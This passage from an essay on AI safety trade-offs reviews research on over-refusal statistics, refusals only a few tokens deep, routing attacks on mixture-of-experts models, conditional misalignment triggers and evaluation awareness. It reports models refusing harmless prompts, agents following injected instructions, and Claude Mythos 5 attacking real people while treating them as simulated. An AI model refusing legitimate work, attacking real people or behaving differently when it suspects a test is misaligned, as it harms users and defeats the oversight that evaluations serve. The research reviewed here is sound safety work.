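| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.2 | 30.0 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 41.7 | 50.4 |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B swap ranks between the last two columns. The DeepSeek model has the lower cost when fewer than about 1.8% of requests are harmful, and the Llama model has the lower cost above that. When 0.5% of requests are harmful, a model that answered everything would have a cost of 10, slightly less than Llama-3-8B. That comparison is unfair to Llama-3-8B because OR-Bench prompts are unusually likely to trigger refusals. On XSTest, another set of alarming but harmless prompts, it refused only 4.22%.

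Across all 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and missed harm were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Models that refused more were not consistently safer, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. The lack of correlation suggests that models differ a good deal in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because if they differed only in their threshold for refusing, those with less over-refusal would miss more harm. The over-refusal figures are more reliable than the missed-harm figures, because the judges largely agreed on which replies were refusals but differed substantially on which were harmful.

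These models are small and most are old. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, tested the newer Qwen3 family. They also trained versions that could look up written safety rules when a request seemed to need it. The reward used a context gate, which gave credit for safe replies to harmful prompts and gave most of the credit for compliance when a prompt was sensitive but harmless. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

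| Test | Error | Default | With a short safety reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Missed harm | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | Missed harm | 56.4% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Missed harm | 67.5% | 39.8% | 3.1% |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 3.2% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | 15.1% | 40.9% | 5.2% |

The short reminder reduced misses but added false alarms, as a change of threshold would. Training cut misses to a few percent without the same rise in over-refusal. However, over-refusal did rise on XSTest, and the large gain on OR-Bench-Hard may partly reflect familiarity, because the training prompts included harmless ones from another part of that benchmark. The same model supplied the safety rewards and judged the safety tests, which could inflate the trained version's safety scores. The judging also counted merely controversial replies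 as harmful, so the default model's misses on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, may be overstated.

Research biology is a harder case for commercial models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave four models 36 prompts five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign prompts 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 42% of the time. Both refused every dual-use prompt every time. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing. Only 12 of the prompts were benign, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between developers is too large to be chance. A developer could defend a very low threshold for refusing in biology because answering a dangerous request could do so much harm, but the model would then refuse nearly every researcher who asks.

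### Ambiguous requests and misleading ones

The control models predicted that errors would cluster at mode boundaries and on ambiguous cues, and the benchmark results initially seem to fit. In its default form, Qwen3-8B missed 1% of the openly harmful requests in StrongREJECT but more than half of the harmful ones in WildChat. It also over-refused five times as often on OR-Bench-Hard as on XSTest.

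Part of that contrast comes from how researchers build hard test sets. OR-Bench-Hard consists of prompts that strong models tended to refuse, so a high error rate there is almost guaranteed. WildJailbreak's requests are hard because their writers disguised them, but they may still be clear to a person who reads them carefully.

Models also wrongly refuse prompts that are unambiguously harmless. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a user wrote of being proud of their Jewish heritage, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. The model seems to have reacted to a word that often appears in hateful text, much as people in the Stroop task react to the written word instead of the colour. The related Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with its overall refusal rate of 8.6%.

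*RefusalBench* reports that ambiguous prompts got the most consistent treatment. Both Claude models refused all the dual-use prompts under all five framings tested, but Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts ranged from 42% to 62% depending on the framing. A low threshold for refusal would produce this pattern, because every ambiguous prompt would fall well above it and the borderline cases would be mostly harmless prompts. Mistral Large 3 normally answered nearly everything, but one framing raised its refusals across all prompts from under 1% to 36%.

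The evidence therefore supports the prediction about boundaries better than the one about ambiguity. Errors and inconsistencies cluster near a model's own threshold, which may be far from the requests that people find hard to judge. To test this directly, researchers could ask many people how likely each prompt is to come from someone who means harm, then compare a model's error rate with their answers.

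### Wrong answers about voting

Some gates sit outside the model, and requests can bypass them. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on common voter questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

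Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had used its developer interface for part of the work (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The testers replied that the web version had given comparable results. That comparison was internal, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), so outsiders can't easily check it.

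The two explanations require different fixes. Anthropic had described a banner on the Claude website that directs people to a nonpartisan voting guide when they ask about registration, polling places or election dates. This banner is a context gate, and it never appears in programs that call the model directly. If the missing safeguards caused the errors, extending them to the developer interface would help. If the website was wrong just as often, the gate may have detected the topic correctly while the model's answer still gave a wrong date.

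The threshold rule also applies here, with a wrong answer in place of a harmful one. Suppose a wrong date harms a voter five times as much as being sent to an official site instead of getting a correct answer. Redirecting is then better whenever the chance of error exceeds one in six. A developer should therefore redirect these questions if its model errs one time in three, but let the model answer if it errs one time in ten.

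Gardner also reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Asking about polling hours in Spanish rather than English is not evidence of harm, so any extra refusals in Spanish were false alarms that affected Spanish-speaking voters.

NPR's own test also found that irrelevant details affected chatbots' answers. At first, all five chatbots it tried declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned being in a hurry, four listed candidates for a liberal or a conservative voter. Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that the company had since updated the default instructions on its website.

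The mix of users also changed quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. Most of those users wanted information. If the number of harmful requests stayed the same while harmless ones grew tenfold, the gate should have required evidence of harm about ten times as strong before switching to the safety mode.

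## Gates that are exploited and gates nobody intended

Some users disguise harmful requests by copying the wording of harmless ones. This pushes the prompt's likelihood ratio towards 1, so the prompt provides almost no evidence of intent. The gate then lets the model answer in full, unless harmful requests are common or a miss would be extremely harmful. Miss rates on plainly worded requests therefore underestimate how often a determined user can get past the gate.

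Gates can also go wrong during training, without any attacker. A model can earn the reward for a safe answer without making the judgement its developers wanted to teach. It can learn to behave badly only in certain contexts, even though nobody intended to build a gate.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

A disguise does the most damage when safety depends on a small part of the model's behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this weakness in the chat models of that time by comparing the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the same models before safety training. On harmful requests, the two versions' probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens of a response and much less after that. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

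Much of the chat models' safety depended on those opening words. Before safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful output on 68.6% of the test requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that starts by refusing seldom goes on to comply. When the chat models' replies were made to start by complying, their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

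The opening of the response thus works as a gate, partly because of how reinforcement learning collects its data. Training scores only the responses the model writes. Suppose a model has learned to refuse immediately and starts to comply only once in 1,000 attempts, and each harmful answer lowers the reward by one point. Learning to recover from a bad start would then raise its average reward by at most 0.001, so training hardly teaches the model to recover. This is true whether the reward is a blend, a gate or a product, since all three score the same responses.

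As a remedy, Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. This often made the models more robust.

### Safety that depends on a few experts

In many current models, a router sends each token to a few of the experts in each layer. Unlike MidPO's two experts, these have no assigned roles. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suspected that safety training can teach the router to avoid the experts that produce harmful answers, while leaving those experts uncorrected.

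Liang and colleagues tested this on OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer. Before safety training, between 10% and 47% of its responses to disguised harmful requests were harmless, depending on the kind of disguise. Safety training that updated all the weights raised this to 99% or 100%. When they then made the trained model process each prompt with the original model's routing, the rate fell to between 54% and 61%. On average, training had raised the rate by 73 percentage points, and restoring the original routing removed 43 of them.

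Their method, RASA, starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, a plain one that the model refuses and a disguised one that it answers. For each expert, they calculate

Δ = P(active | disguised prompt) − P(active | plain prompt)

and treat the experts with the highest values as the ones that need repair. Training then alternates between two steps. With the router frozen, it teaches those experts, about 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse. With the experts frozen, it teaches the router to handle a disguised prompt like its plain counterpart.

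After training on all three disguises, 98% to 100% of OLMoE's responses were harmless. In the routing test, 94% to 96% of responses from versions trained with RASA were still harmless under the original routing. That test favours RASA, because RASA's second step keeps the routing close to the original. Restoring the old weights in the repaired experts is a better test, and it lowered the harmless rate from 100% to 31%. Restoring them in an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Liang and colleagues also designed an attack to steer around the repaired experts. It succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% against the model with ordinary safety training.

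The repair can be narrow, however. After training on only one kind of disguise, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, gave only harmless responses to that kind but no harmless responses to another. Training on all three kinds together fixed this but raised over-refusal from 5% to 24%. With ordinary safety training, over-refusal was 50% or more. Against attackers who adapted over several turns, even an extended version of RASA kept only about half of the conversations harmless.

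### Refusing without recognising the threat

A refusal earns the same safety reward whether the model has recognised an attack or refuses everything. Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, tried to remove this shortcut. Their model first writes a short plan, which users don't see. The plan labels the prompt as harmless, as an attempt to get harmful content or as an attempt to extract hidden instructions, and then commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting. A program checks the plan against the prompt's true label. The main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

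| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

A safe answer therefore earns 2.5 points less if the plan is wrong. The full reward adds a weighted sum of separate scores for safety, leaks, the plan, helpfulness and format. In the table, an unsafe answer earns more than a safe one when the plan is wrong, so these scores also have to correct for that.

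Jampani and colleagues compared this reward with the weighted sum alone, using the same model, data and component scores. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Over-refusal | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 63.0% |
| After imitating example plans and answers | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning without a plan | 15.6% | 20.5% |
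| Then reinforcement learning with the weighted sum | 11.0% | 24.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the gated reward | 2.0% | 11.6% |

The gated reward reduced over-refusal to 2.0%, from 11.0% with the weighted sum, although the untrained model over-refused even less. It also halved the rate of successful attacks. This is a rare direct comparison between a weighted sum and a conditional reward, and the difference is large. But the test used 300 harmless prompts from ordinary conversations, so it doesn't measure over-refusal on harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a model half the size, over-refusal rose from 7.7% before any training to 11.0% at the end.

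The plans were also less accurate than the answers. The 3-billion-parameter model named the right threat in 72% of its plans, but about 95% of its answers were appropriate, averaged over the three kinds of prompt. So many good answers followed a wrong or malformed plan. A developer who reads the plans can find some of the model's mistakes, but can't assume that each plan determined the answer after it.

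### A gate learned by accident

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Two proposed remedies are to mix good examples with the bad ones and to train the model on good behaviour afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that both can leave a model that behaves well until something in the prompt resembles the bad examples.

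In their simplest experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The researchers then asked the model general questions with and without a reference to the sea or fishing. It never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was also zero for a bored user on a road trip and 8.7% for one on a fishing trip. The training objective was the same for every recipe, but poison appeared only with fish, so the model learned a gate from the data.

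A second experiment mixed two very different kinds of data, insecure code and helpful conversation. The test questions were unrelated to programming, but half of the tests included an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the training data | Test prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ordinary | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
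| 20% | Code format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Ordinary | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 90% | Code format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In earlier experiments, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without any coding cue, which an ordinary safety test would catch. Adding good examples to the training data removed nearly all of this misbehaviour, but the model still often misbehaved when the cue was present. For GPT-4o, a mix with 20% insecure code did almost as much harm as one with 90%.

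The two models differed more when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for teaching a class. Earlier work had found no emergent misalignment from this dataset. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary prompts, but when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Developers can't assume that a dataset that is safe for one model is safe for another.

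Training on good data after the insecure code reduced misalignment more than mixing did. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On prompts in the code format, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned. This was ten times the rate on ordinary prompts, but far below the rates in the table.

They also examined inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training Claude. The developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to produce it only on request. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without the added instruction, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same format as those 90 questions. Training with the instruction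 nearly eliminated this in most runs when the test prompt left the instruction out, but the rate was close to 100% when the prompt included it. Even the opposite instruction, to never adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

The added instruction works much like the strings Si and colleagues used to switch modes, except that the developer does not intend to use it again. It is also less selective, perhaps because ordinary words, unlike a random string, resemble many other prompts.

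Training a model on its own replies reduced the problem, as did including written reasoning in the training data. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 was given the training instruction and asked general questions. It gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of them if it had been trained on another model's replies, and to 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on a reasoning model's replies without the reasoning also lowered it, to 6.3%, so the reasoning text explains only part of the improvement.

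All these experiments used deliberately bad data and trained models to imitate fixed examples. They show that a gate can form by accident, but not how often this happens in released models.

### Safe in conversation, unsafe as an agent

In 2025, Anthropic found a similar gap in a more realistic setting, as Dubiński and colleagues recount. Its researchers studied models that had learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Nobody had told the models to treat the two settings differently, but the safety training had covered only chat-like prompts.

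Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why good behaviour on safety tests may not carry over to agents. A typical test describes a situation in a short paragraph and asks the model what it would do. An agent in the same situation receives a long stream of files, emails and messages, and may have to infer the important facts from them. It also issues commands instead of choosing between listed options, and sees the results before it acts again. With so many differences, a model could learn one behaviour for describing an action and another for taking it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their argument is preliminary, because whether the two diverge is an empirical question.

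A real incident suggests that they can. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

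The software around a model may also matter. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that came across malicious instructions during ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 40.0% of cases with one agent framework and 48.6% with another. The benchmark has only 120 cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

The main evidence that safety training can last comes from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). The experiment used 144 simulated tasks in which an agent could cause harm by the way it carried out a legitimate request. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. A small Qwen model guessed the new dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

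Plaut trained four open models with DPO, first for safety (S) and then for helpfulness (H), and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = [safety(S, then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)]

A persistence of 0 means that helpfulness training completely undid the earlier safety training, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness, with an average persistence of 0.11 or less.

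This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding. Plaut's safety training used agentic tasks and the tests used others from the same set, so the training had covered the test context. The developers' own safety training hadn't prepared the models well for these tasks. Before Plaut's training, every open model tested scored poorly on safety, mostly because it acted at the first opportunity without checking. Plaut also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo anything.

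Plaut also trained the models on the average of the safety and helpfulness scores, a fixed blend with equal weights. This gave no better trade-off than training on the two aims in sequence, even though the data included GPT-5.1 responses that scored well on both. However, the averaged scores yielded far fewer training pairs, so the blend may have lacked data.

### What a uniform reward leaves open

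Defenders of the fixed blend can argue that one objective for every prompt leaves fewer conditions in which bad behaviour goes untested. These results weaken that argument, because the weights are uniform only over the prompts used in training. Leaving out the KL penalty, the blend maximises

J(π) = Σ D(x) · E[w·h(x, y) + (1 − w)·s(x, y)]

where the sum runs over prompts x, D(x) is the share of training devoted to each one, and the expectation is over the responses y that the policy π gives. If D(x) is zero for agentic tasks, two policies that behave identically in chat earn exactly the same J, even if one is safe as an agent and the other is not. The KL penalty doesn't separate them either, since training computes it on the same prompts.

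How the model generalises determines which of the two policies emerges. Often it generalises well, because the same weights serve every context. But neither a fixed blend in the reward nor an output-based objective guarantees an ungated model, because both score only the responses that training collects. A developer who chooses a blend to avoid gates still has to check the finished model for them.

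### Training for the same behaviour in every context

One remedy is to reward consistency directly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, group prompts that express the same intent in different ways, such as a multiple-choice question and a misleadingly worded open-ended request. Let R₁ and R₂ be the model's average losses (negated rewards) on two versions. An obvious penalty for inconsistency is (R₁ − R₂)², but training can shrink it either by making the model better on the harder version or by making it worse on the easier one.

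Their method, called AIR, avoids this by choosing as an anchor a version whose answers a program can check, such as the multiple-choice question. The penalty becomes

Σ (R_c − R_anchor)²

where c runs over the open-ended versions, and each training step treats R_anchor as a constant. The penalty can then fall only if the open-ended versions move towards the anchor. This works in both directions. If the model does better on the open-ended versions than on the anchor, the penalty pulls them down, on the assumption that the extra reward comes from fooling the scorer. Genuinely better behaviour would suffer too.

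Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without this penalty. The table gives results on safety prompts from a different source than the training prompts.

| Model | Single prompts correct | Every version in the group correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen with ordinary GRPO | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen with GRPO and the symmetric penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% |
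| Qwen with GRPO and AIR | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The percentages fit groups of four prompts. If errors were random, a model that was right 73.0% of the time would get all four right in about 28% of groups, but the ordinary model did so in only half that many. Its errors must have been spread so that most groups contained at least one, as would happen if it usually failed on one kind of wording. With AIR, random errors would give 61%, almost exactly the observed rate. The training seems to have removed the dependence on wording and left errors that are closer to random.

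In another experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately used a bad scorer for the open-ended prompts, which gave full reward to any reply containing a stock phrase of refusal. A model trained the ordinary way got nearly perfect scores from it, but a stricter judge rated the model's behaviour poorly. The model trained with AIR also scored well with the bad scorer but did much better with the strict judge, because it still had to match its performance on the anchors.

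The safety prompts came from a set of harmful requests, so these results are little evidence about over-refusal. A model that refused every open-ended request would also look consistent. The groups also contained only single prompts. Consistency across wordings doesn't guarantee consistency between chat and agentic work, and training can include only the contexts someone has thought of.

### When a model suspects a test

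Situations that don't look like tests may be the hardest to include in training. A model that can tell when developers are testing it can distinguish nearly every safety evaluation from ordinary use. If training penalises bad behaviour only in situations that look like tests, the model could learn to behave well only in those situations.

Recent models often notice cues that suggest a test, but this alone doesn't show that the cues change their behavior. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have otherwise.

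But when a model suspects it is being tested, the results show little about how it acts when it suspects nothing. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down, and developers may find unwritten suspicion harder to notice in future. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

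Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they suspect a test without writing it down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript of an automated audit. The judge connected an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. This is some evidence of a gate, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

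The direction matters because a model that suspects a test can also behave worse. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. If a model allows itself more in a simulation, mistaking the real world for one puts it in the wrong mode and can harm real people. The model may also have attacked anyway and used the reasoning only as an excuse. A developer could test which explanation is right by running the same task with and without the signs that suggest a test, and comparing what the model does.
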